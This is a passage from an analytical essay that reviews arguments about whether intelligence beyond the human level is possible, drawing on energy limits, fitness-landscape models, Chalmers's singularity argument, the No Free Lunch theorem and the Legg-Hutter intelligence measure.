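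In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers makes a much stronger claim than Laughlin's, calling our current intelligence "a physical boundary that we cannot cross". (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a machine that can do everything a human can, including physical work.) He argues that the calories available to an animal limit how many neurons it can have. In his account, cooking raised the limit for humans, but we have since reached a new one. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he says that if human brains were any bigger, her gut could not supply enough nutrients to keep both alive. He explicitly rejects the idea that the birth canal is the obstacle to bigger brains.

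In the post, Dettmers gives no figures for how much energy a pregnant woman can absorb or how much more a larger fetal brain would need. He claims, without citing a source, that a primate's number of neurons can be calculated "within 99% accuracy" from its average calorie intake. He has since written that an AI model produced more than 95 per cent of the post's text from his dictation. The numbers need independent support, though the use of AI doesn't make the argument wrong.

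Even if he is right about energy, the limit applies most directly to the brains of newborns. A newborn's brain is only about a third of its adult size, and the energy for the rest of its growth comes from milk and then from food that anyone can provide. A species could therefore evolve larger adult brains by letting them grow for longer, without increasing the energy needed for pregnancy. Bostrom and colleagues note that a longer period of growth after birth would have eased both the squeeze in the birth canal and the demand for energy around the time of birth. It would also have meant a longer childhood, which was far more dangerous among hunter-gatherers than it is today. Pregnancy can still limit adult brain size indirectly, but how tightly depends on how long parents can keep a slow-growing child alive.

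Dettmers could reply that nearly all the neurons of the cortex form before birth, and that their number may matter more than the size of the brain. In a 2005 review of the traits that predict intelligence across species, Roth and Ursula Dicke found only one tight correlation, which was with the number of neurons in the cortex combined with the speed of their activity. A mother would have to support any extra neurons during pregnancy. But young neurons are small and have few connections, so they should need much less energy then than in adulthood. Without an estimate of the difference, we can't say how many more a mother could support.

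The example of cooking also counts against the word "cannot". Before our ancestors cooked, the limit on their energy supply would have looked just as physical, but it rose when they began to cook.

### Culture as a ceiling

James Miles defends the most extreme version of this view in an article in Philosophy Now. He thinks that intelligence has two ceilings, and his argument doesn't rely on limits on energy or wiring. The lower ceiling applies to animals without language. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, which makes large groups unstable. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while the more intelligent chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Since complex reasoning depends on many individuals dividing up the work and learning from earlier generations, small groups keep intelligence low.

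Humans broke through this ceiling when their brains became complex enough for language and shared concepts, which allowed strangers to cooperate in groups of thousands. Miles builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted this change, like the origin of sexual reproduction, among eight major transitions in the history of life. But Miles argues that from then on, culture held groups together and shaped people's behavior, so natural selection no longer made anyone smarter. He expects this upper ceiling to hold everywhere in the universe. Aliens might have far better technology than ours, but they would be no more intelligent, because their evolution would also have stopped when their culture began.

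Natural selection still acts on people who have culture, as long as some leave more surviving children than others and inherited differences are part of the reason. Culture can also create new selection pressures. Most humans lose the ability to digest the sugar in milk after infancy, but once people kept dairy animals, those who retained the ability had an advantage. Bostrom and colleagues report that selection has favoured this ability in adults over the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, and that about 35 per cent of adults now have it. Whether anything similar happened to intelligence is a question for geneticists, and can't be settled by pointing out that humans have culture.

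Even if selection for intelligence did stop when culture began, it would not follow that humans had reached a limit, as Miles claims they have. They would have stopped at whatever level they happened to be at. Better brains would remain possible, but no process would be producing them. This is very close to Bostrom's picture of a species that was just clever enough to start a civilisation and has hardly changed since.

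### From brains to machines

The physiological evidence makes it plausible that the human brain is at or near the optimum for an animal that thinks with neurons, lives on what it can forage and carries its young in a womb. That would explain why natural selection was unlikely to make humans much cleverer under those conditions, even with another million years.

Miles applies his ceilings only to minds that evolve naturally. Extending them to machines would require a further premise, either that the constraints on brains also apply to machines or that different constraints stop machines at about the same level. Miles adds neither premise, and he treats artificial general intelligence as a real possibility. He fears it because he thinks it would probably lack human compassion.

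Scientific American comes closer to the first premise. Laughlin's trade-off between information, energy and noise applies to computer chips as well as neurons, since transistors also become unreliable when they are too small. But this doesn't mean chips and neurons have the same limit, because two devices can both lose reliability as they shrink and still differ a millionfold in signal speed. The article also notes that engineers might redesign chips around entirely new technologies, whereas evolution is restricted to parts that are half a billion years old.

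Dettmers also extends the view to machines, writing that digital computation is close to reaching "the same limits". His reasons concern memory and chip design and are independent of his argument about pregnancy. If he is right about both, one limit depends on how much food a pregnant woman can absorb and the other on how quickly a chip can fetch data. There is no obvious reason for the two to fall at the same level of intelligence. To rule out superhuman machines, he would have to show that the limit on computers lies at or below the level of the best humans.

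## The view that nothing guarantees a way to higher intelligence

A person can reject every argument for a nearby limit on intelligence and still doubt that anyone will ever build a better mind. Even if physics permits one, people may never find the design, or the only way to reach it may require intermediate stages that don't work.

The strongest argument for this view is that a better mind could be possible but too hard to find. Suppose a mind depends on 100 yes-or-no design choices, and exactly one combination thinks much better than a human. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The better mind is physically possible in this example, but nobody will find it unless the other designs give some clue to where it is. If each right choice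 made a design slightly better, a searcher could reach the best design in at most 100 improvements.

### Nobody knows how far off the limit is

A person can hold this view without being pessimistic about machines. Walsh, a computer scientist, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he doubts the "singularity", in which machines redesign themselves and grow exponentially more intelligent. One of his arguments applies to any kind of progress. Physical laws limit every thinking machine, and complex systems can also have limits that don't appear in any basic law. For example, primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and from this correlation researchers infer that a human can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have a similar limit.

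Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are near such a limit, but he also sees "little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond our own intelligence". He therefore disagrees with people who think a nearby limit would be a strange coincidence. He grants that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains, so he is neutral mainly about limits that come from complexity, about which nobody knows much.

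Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that the limits certainly exist but may be so far away that no machine would ever reach them. That is true, but it leaves open whether they are in fact that far away. Yampolskiy argues that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, so it would improve intelligence if intelligence can be improved. He concedes that this possibility "remains a speculation", and calls that probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

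In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) makes the idea of a limit more exact. The Legg-Hutter score, which Hutter helped devise, has a maximum. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a player who never loses from any position and wins whenever the opponent makes a mistake could not become more intelligent. A faster computer would only make the same moves sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end takes far too much computation, so players can get closer to it without reaching it.

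It is much harder to say where people stand on a scale like this. Hutter finds no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology could produce, and he thinks the progression from worms to dogs to people makes more intelligent machines plausible. But he notes that behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to be sensible when we know what the person wanted, so people may be better at reaching their goals than they seem. He doubts that we are already close to optimal, but "cannot rule it out either." Even if we are, a small advantage might matter a great deal, which Hutter compares to sports where a split second decides who wins.

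### Chalmers's attempt at a guarantee

The most careful attempt to supply the missing guarantee comes from David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first argues that people can build a machine of human-level intelligence. Evolution produced such intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. He then argues that a superhuman machine would soon follow:

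1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

The conclusion holds only if nothing stops people from using their abilities. A war might do so, or a decision to stop the research.

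The second and third premises follow almost directly from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but clearly isn't extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are different, because people have been able to improve almost every program they have written. If the first human-level AI came from a method that can't be extended, he expects it to help people find one that can.

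This makes the premise plausible, but nobody can check beforehand that a method will keep working past the human level. Calling a method "extendible" assumes that it won't stop working once machines match the best human performance, though it might.

Walsh disputes the same premise. He says progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a level on a task beyond which further tuning doesn't help. A system that gets better at recognising speech doesn't become better at designing learning algorithms as a result. In 2016 he added that every improvement to deep learning, the use of many-layered artificial neural networks, had come from human researchers. That was true at the time, but machines that do research could change it. It also doesn't fully answer Chalmers's argument, which requires only that somebody, not necessarily the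 machine, improve the method. Walsh accepts this when he says that we may reach superhuman machines by programming much of them "painfully ourselves".

Chalmers is open about what could go wrong. There may be no minds much better than ours. There may be better minds that humans are not clever enough to build. Or each improvement may be smaller than the last, which he considers perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying these out,

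1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point, however many generations they built.

Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, even though its terms keep shrinking. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, then 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence would have no ceiling, but its growth could still be too slow to be useful. It would take about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. At one generation a day, the doubling would take less than two years and the tenfold growth more than 16 million years.

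Chalmers thinks people are more likely to stop for lack of will than because of any of these obstacles. He sees a case for expecting progress to continue but says he can't offer a knockdown argument, and he makes his premises explicit without presenting them as guaranteed. He also considers the worry that improving on the human mind by gradual steps might lead to a local peak, a point from which no small step leads higher.

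### A landscape with eight designs

We can see how this happens on a landscape small enough to check by hand. Suppose a design has three switches, each set to 0 or 1, which gives eight possible designs. A climber starts at one of them and repeatedly flips the one switch that raises the score most, stopping when no single flip would raise it.

| Design | Score | Best single change | End of the climb |
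|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | to 100 (4) | 110 (5) |
| 100 | 4 | to 110 (5) | 110 (5) |
| 101 | 1 | to 100 (4) | 110 (5) |
| 110 | 5 | none | 110 (5) |
| 010 | 2 | to 011 (8) | 011 (8) |
| 001 | 2 | to 011 (8) | 011 (8) |
| 111 | 3 | to 011 (8) | 011 (8) |
| 011 | 8 | none | 011 (8) |

Half the starting points lead to the local peak at 110, which scores 5, and half lead to the highest peak at 011, which scores 8. The two peaks are only two changes apart, but a climber at 110 has to accept a lower score first to reach 011. Changing the first switch leads to 010, which scores 2, and changing the third leads to 111, which scores 3. The climber also can't tell from a score of 5 whether any design scores 8.

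The result depends on how the climber chooses its steps. Natural selection may spread a good mutation before the best one turns up. If the climber accepts any improvement, 101, 010, 001 and 111 can each lead to either peak. Seven of the eight designs then have an uphill route to the lower peak, and five have one to the higher peak. A climber that starts at random and picks randomly among its improvements reaches the higher peak only a third of the time.

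Saying that a lineage is "on the slope of the highest peak" can mean that it is bound to reach the peak or only that it could. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the theory by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), distinguishes these two meanings. If lineages always take the best step, each starting point leads to one peak, so slopes can't overlap. If they can take any uphill step, a lineage may be on the slopes of many peaks at once. The argument that humans are probably on the wrong slope usually assumes that they can be on only one.

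### How many peaks are there?

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model, which generates landscapes with more or fewer peaks. N is the number of switches. Each switch's contribution to the total score depends on its own setting and the settings of K other switches. The model draws the contributions at random.

When K is 0, the switches don't affect one another. Each has a better setting however the others are set, so there is one peak and every climber reaches it. When K is N − 1, every switch depends on all the others. Changing any one replaces every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated.

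Counting the peaks in a fully random landscape is easy. Each design has N neighbours, and it is a local peak if it scores higher than all of them. Any of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ designs, and the expected number of local peaks is

2ᴺ / (N + 1).

For three switches this gives 8/4 = 2, which happens to match the table. For 20 switches it gives 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000. If all the peaks had equally large slopes, a blind climber would have about one chance in 50,000 of finding the highest.

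A local peak is usually a good design, even on a random landscape. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Srivastava and colleagues' formula gives the average local peak a score of (N + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of switches. With 20 switches the score is 21/22, which beats about 95 per cent of all designs. Roughly 48,000 designs are still better, but none can be reached from the peak by a single change.

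The one-in-50,000 figure also depends on the slopes being equal, and there is good reason to think they aren't. In most real systems a small change usually has a small effect, so neighbouring designs have similar scores. *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) reports that in the NK model high peaks tend to lie near other high peaks, with large slopes between the clusters. A climber that reaches one high peak may be able to move to a higher one nearby if mutations are frequent enough. The chance of being on a good slope therefore depends on how rugged the landscape is, meaning roughly how many peaks it has and how abruptly scores change between neighbours.

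### A measured landscape

For most of the twentieth century biologists could only argue about this with models. In 2023 Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues reported an almost completely measured landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Since each letter can take four values, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. The team grew them together in the antibiotic and measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of them by comparing how common each was before and after.

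About 93 per cent of the variants hardly worked. Papkou and colleagues focused on a connected region of 135,178 variants, made up of the working ones and their neighbours, and found 514 local peaks. Of these, 408 were lower than the original gene and only 74 were high. Wright would have expected most populations to get stuck on the low peaks.

In computer simulations of evolution on this landscape, more than 75 per cent of the populations reached one of the 74 high peaks, although these make up only 14 per cent of all peaks. Much of the difference arises because the high peaks could be reached by uphill steps from far more variants. The median for the high peaks was 93,597 variants, or 69 per cent of the region, while half of the low peaks could be reached from 28 or fewer. The variants leading to each high peak overlapped so much that most populations could have reached several of these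 peaks, and chance decided which.

Few individual routes went uphill all the way. Of the shortest routes to a peak, 21 per cent did from five changes away, and only 1 per cent did from nine. But nine changes can happen in as many as 9! = 362,880 different orders, so 1 per cent could be about 3,600 routes, and a population needs only one of them to reach the peak.

Biologists disagree about whether this landscape is very rugged, so it is less clear what the result implies for rugged landscapes. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) calls it highly rugged by any measure. On a fully random landscape, a variant with 27 neighbours has a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak, so the region's 18,019 working variants would have about 640 peaks, not far above the 514 that Papkou and colleagues found. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks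 in Fitness Landscapes*, instead shuffled the measured fitness values among the variants and counted the peaks again. They found about 1,500 when they shuffled only the working variants and about 5,900 when they shuffled all of them. Compared with those shuffled landscapes, the real one is fairly smooth, which would help to explain why climbing it was easy.

Li and Zhang also studied five other measured landscapes, including one for a yeast gene and one for a coronavirus protein. The chance of ending on one of the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on fully random landscapes. Blind climbing did better than picking a peak at random in every case. Higher peaks had larger slopes on every landscape Li and Zhang examined, but on some landscapes most climbers still didn't reach one of the top peaks.

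Whether a climber is likely to end up high depends on how the peaks and uphill routes are arranged, as well as on how many peaks there are. When each switch in the NK model interacts with only a few others, there are relatively few peaks, yet Srivastava and colleagues report that long uphill routes disappear as the number of switches grows. The interactions create small obstacles that block every long route. Fully random landscapes have far more peaks and also far more routes. With four options at each site, the average peak has an uphill route from about 53 per cent of all designs. Srivastava and colleagues also built a landscape in which low peaks have large slopes, to show that height and slope size needn't go together.

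The measurements cover short stretches of genes or proteins and simple properties such as growth in an antibiotic. Nobody has measured anything similar for intelligence, so these results can't show that the human lineage is on a good slope, but they do show that the existence of hundreds of poor peaks is weak evidence that the lineage is on a bad slope.

### Peaks that take too long to reach

A climber can fail even when there is a single peak and no valley to cross. Srivastava and colleagues describe 2019 work by the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev, who constructed single-peak landscapes where a climber that always takes the best step needs an enormous number of steps. In one with just 120 sites, a population that completed one improvement every second would need more time to reach the peak than has passed since the Big Bang.

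If the 120 sites didn't affect one another, the climb would take at most 120 steps, or two minutes. On Kaznatcheev's landscapes, each change can alter which settings are best at other sites, so the climber has to reverse earlier changes again and again. This makes the route extremely long, even though every step is an improvement.

Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from this, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common, or exist at all outside mathematics. The models also greatly simplify evolution. Still, the result means that even if someone showed that an unbroken uphill route leads from human minds to much better ones, they would also need to show that anybody could travel it in time.

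### Jumping valleys and changing the score

Evolution isn't quite as restricted as the climber, which has so far moved one step at a time. In a large population, a few carriers of a harmful mutation may survive long enough for one of their descendants to acquire a second mutation that more than makes up for it. On the eight-design landscape, a population at 110 would always contain a few 111s, and one of these might produce a 011 before they died out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, and it becomes less likely when many mutations are needed together.

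Chalmers calls the engineer's version "hill-leaping". At 110, someone who knew the scores would simply change the first and third switches together.

But a designer making a long leap needs either luck or a theory of why some designs think better than others, because there are soon too many combinations to try. With 1,000 switches, there are about 500,000 ways to change two at once and about 8 trillion ways to change five. Chalmers allows that some regions may be unreachable by either climbing or leaping. He believes that the two together can take us far beyond ordinary human abilities, but his reasons are general ones about the number of possible routes.

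Designers can also change how the options are scored. Suppose that 111 scores only 3 for fitness because it needs a lot of food, but would score 6 for reasoning alone. If the other scores stay the same, a climber at 110 can now go from 5 to 6 to 8 without its score falling. The valley was there only because the fitness score took the need for food into account. A new score can also create obstacles. If 000 scored 6 for reasoning, it would become a local peak, and a climber that started there would be stuck.

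Chalmers also replies that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions. The more ways there are to change a design, the less likely it is that all of them make it worse. On a fully random landscape, the chance that a given design is a local peak falls from 1 in 21 with 20 switches to 1 in 1,001 with 1,000. The total number of peaks still rises, because the number of designs grows much faster than that chance falls. Srivastava and colleagues also report that on some partly smooth landscapes, giving each site more options increased the number of uphill routes to the highest peak but reduced the share of all uphill routes that lead there. Extra dimensions therefore make it easier to keep climbing, but not necessarily to reach the highest peak.

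Training a neural network by gradient descent is a search in a very large number of dimensions. The score is the network's error, so good designs are low points rather than peaks. The method stops where the ground is flat, but a flat place is a trap only if the error rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat place would be a trap one time in four with two directions and about one time in a million with 20. Large networks have billions of numbers to adjust, so at nearly every flat place some direction would still lead down.

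The directions in a real network aren't independent, so this calculation explains why a two-dimensional picture may exaggerate the danger but doesn't prove that training succeeds. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding the lowest error. On a curve with two dips, for example, it can settle in the shallower one if it starts above it. Low error is also only a stand-in for intelligence, much as fitness was in evolution. The choice of target matters too, since game-playing programs that learned from their own games have gone beyond human practice.

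When training stalls, engineers can also enlarge the network. Walsh reports that the big advances in speech recognition and computer vision before 2016 came largely from more data and larger networks. He cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that earlier networks had failed at continuous speech because they "were not big enough". A larger network can be adjusted in directions that the smaller one lacked, so training may be able to continue from a point where the smaller one was stuck. Evolution can do something similar when a gene duplicates, but an engineer can multiply the size of a network in a single project. However, each enlargement needs more computing power, and it may not work even if the last one did.

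### How much of the slope argument survives

If a landscape is rugged, it is reasonable to doubt that humans are on the slope of the highest peak, in the sense that gradual improvement would probably not end at the single best design. Li and Zhang think a blind climber is unlikely to reach the highest peak of a landscape with many peaks. The populations that Papkou and colleagues simulated mostly reached one of 74 high peaks, not the highest.

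The argument is much weaker against reaching high peaks in general. On every landscape that Li and Zhang tested, blind climbers were more likely to reach high peaks than low ones, and where slopes overlap, a lineage can have uphill paths to dozens of high peaks at once. A machine can be superhuman without being the best possible mind, so a peak below the highest may be high enough.

So the slope argument gives little reason to expect that superhuman intelligence is out of reach. The claim that nothing guarantees a way to it is better supported. Chalmers's premises are plausible but unproven, and superhuman intelligence might not be reached even if physics permits it, some routes offer improvement at every step, or improvement never stops. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure likely. Nothing guarantees that a fair coin will come up heads at least once in 20 tosses, yet the chance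 that it won't is about one in a million. Nobody can use the blindness of evolution to calculate the chance of failing to reach superhuman intelligence. That chance depends on how well people and machines do when they try to go further, which is why Walsh could consistently predict superhuman machines and deny that they are inevitable.

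## The view that there is no single scale on which to be higher

A landscape gives each design one height. For bacteria in an antibiotic, that height depends on how well they grow. But a mind does many things, and two minds may each be better than the other at some of them. If so, it may be wrong to picture a single summit with humans somewhere below it. Kelly and several AI researchers argue along these lines. The physicist David Deutsch also rejects the picture, but for almost the opposite reason. He thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could, so no higher kind of mind is possible.

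### Many kinds of thinking

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly disputes that superhuman intelligence is inevitable, mainly because he thinks intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, including deduction, spatial reasoning and several kinds of memory. People often picture it as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. But a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Nobody has found a correct way to rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus, and Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

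Kelly expects people to build many new kinds of mind. He expects some to do things no person can, but none to do everything better than we do. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution. As a group, these machines can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone, but after 200 years no single one beats an average person at every physical task. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do none of it as well as a specialist.

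The animal examples show that some pairs of minds can't be clearly ranked, but other pairs may be rankable. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, we can rank them without deciding which tasks matter most. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that is like a human mind but answers faster.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds on Kelly's argument in a 2017 essay that now appears in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it could not exist. Hoel argues that fitness has no global maximum because adapting to one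 environment usually makes an organism worse suited to others. He thinks the same is true of intelligence, and that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, instantly spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, tell a funny story and factor enormous numbers.

But a superhuman mind only has to outperform people, not beat every specialist at its own speciality as Hoel's imaginary organism must. Hoel later added in a note that individual AI systems now do well at many tasks, and that he expects machines with human-level general intelligence in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. Both claims can hold only if the trade-offs allow a machine as general as a person but rule out a much better one, and he doesn't explain why they would.

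A reader of the essay objected that trade-offs haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader wrote that there may be a boundary beyond which every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but that humans could be far from it.

### Are people generalists?

The AI researcher François Chollet defends a more careful version of this view. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor, called g. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that we would find the same pattern if we tested people on running, swimming and sit-ups. We could call the common factor physical fitness, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests, too, contain only tasks that people can do, so we can't use g to judge how well people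 would do at other tasks.

Chollet gives examples of tasks that don't suit human minds. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, probably because the task resembles everyday navigation. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are very good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and can hardly do it in four.

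Still, Chollet finds human adaptability remarkable. People evolved on the savannah, yet they can climb Everest and learn linear algebra. He rejects any absolute scale of intelligence, but thinks we can compare minds over a chosen range of tasks, such as the ones people care about. He sees no reason why humans should be the most efficient learners possible within that range, and he accepts that people may build machines that surpass them.

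In December 2025 this question led to a public argument between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", arguing that the term means human-level intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. According to Fast Company (2025), he said human intelligence seems general only because there are many problems people can't imagine. He also said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search many lines of play.

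Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Although humans play chess imperfectly, he was more impressed that they had invented it.

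LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if the brain could in theory learn anything, its finite time, memory and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They want researchers to give up the goal of generality and aim for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", as well as at useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns.

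A system that met this description and had learned most human tasks would have superhuman intelligence. LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree much more about what to call human intelligence and how to build something better than about whether machines can surpass it. They agreed at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

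Goldfeder and colleagues think a machine that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either, a claim that would matter here if it held for every kind of system. Like Hoel, they appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It concerns search. A problem f gives a value to each of a finite number of options. A search method examines options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has seen to choose the next option. Let Φ be any measure of how good the values are after m options. Then for any two methods A and B,

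Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B),

where E is the expected score and the sum runs over every possible problem f, counting each one once. In other words, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, no search method beats another. This includes choosing at random. Even a method that tries to go downhill finds high points as well as one that climbs.

A small example shows why. Three drawers in a row contain the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the aim is to open the drawer with the 3 in as few tries as possible. If all six possible orders are equally likely, finding a 1 in one drawer gives no clue about which of the others holds the 3. Every method therefore takes two tries on average.

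Now suppose that the numbers always rise from one end to the other, so only 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 can occur. Someone who opens the left drawer first either finds the 3 or knows that it is at the other end, and needs 1.5 tries on average. Starting in the middle takes 2.5 tries on average, because the middle drawer always holds the 2 and gives no clue about which end has the 3. Starting at the left is now better because it makes use of the pattern in the numbers.

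The theorem holds only if there is no such pattern. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods perform equally on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the values of any problem always gives a problem in the set. A set in which the numbers always rise fails this test, because shuffling 1-2-3 can give 2-1-3. The six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3 can form 63 sets of one or more orders, and only the set of all six passes. Igel and Toussaint say the sets of problems that people meet in practice are unlikely to pass.

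Similar theorems apply to learning from examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates equal weighting with the colour of the sky. If every possible sequence of colours is equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

Our world is much more regular than random data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure regularity by how far a computer can compress data. At most about one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more, but real data usually compress very well. The regularities also seem to carry over between subjects. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about airline delays and clicks on adverts into images and gave them to neural networks designed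 for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that giving some problems more weight than others isn't enough to determine which method to use, since a method also has to suit the problems that actually arise. For example, most scientists choose the theory that best predicts data they had set aside. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the theory that predicts worst would work just as well. Wolpert says preferring the usual practice relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

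None of this rules out superhuman machines. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than lizards or random guessing, so if the theorem ruled out machines surpassing people, it would also rule out people surpassing lizards. Hoel recognises that the theorem gives equal weight to unrealistic problems, and relies instead on a looser principle that gains in one area usually come with losses in another.

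Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with a fixed amount of energy can't devote much to each of infinitely many tasks. That is true, but people care about a finite number of tasks, and learning one often helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this for related tasks, though unrelated ones can interfere with each other. They also compare a specialist and a generalist with the same resources, but a generalist with thousands of times the energy of a human brain could be worse than specialist machines at everything and still better than people.

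### A single scale, for a chosen weighting

The Legg-Hutter score shows that a single scale is possible if some tasks count for more than others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as a weighted sum of its performance:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could produce, V is how well the agent does there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's gets 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the weight.

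But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose the only two tasks are mazes and card games. Anna scores 0.9 on mazes and 0.2 on card games, while Ben scores 0.3 and 0.8. In a language where mazes take 3 bits and card games take 5, Anna gets about 0.119 overall and Ben gets 0.063. In a language where the lengths are swapped, Anna gets about 0.053 and Ben gets 0.109, so their ranking reverses even though their scores on each task are the same.

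Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change how agents rank. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that some choices give AIXI, the idealised agent that was supposed to have the highest possible score, a score arbitrarily close to the lowest. For any agent that a computer can run, some choice gives a score arbitrarily close to the highest. These are extreme cases. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the score into a practical test. Agents that researchers expected to be more intelligent did score higher, but the test used only one simple language, with minor variations, so we don't know how much the choice matters in ordinary cases.

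Giving simple environments more weight is also a choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. Someone who cares about complicated problems might reasonably want different weights. Anyone who chooses weights therefore gets a scale for intelligence, but the score doesn't single out one natural scale.

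### Better at everything people care about

In some comparisons the weights don't matter. The following table compares the best human at each task with two imaginary machines.

| Task | Best human | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 95 | 70 |
| Writing novels | 70 | 40 | 75 |
| Negotiating | 65 | 50 | 66 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 80 | 30 | 90 |

If all four tasks count equally, the humans average about 69 and machine A about 54. If proving theorems counts for 70 per cent and the other tasks for 10 per cent each, the humans get 63.5 and machine A gets 78.5. People who disagree about which tasks matter most will therefore disagree about whether machine A is more intelligent than the humans, and Kelly would be right that the question has no single answer.

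Machine B is ahead of the humans in every row, so it beats them whatever the weights are. The units in different rows don't need to be comparable, because we only compare scores within each row. It makes sense to call machine B superhuman even though it isn't at the top of a universal scale. It loses to machine A at proving theorems, and a squirrel may be better at finding acorns.

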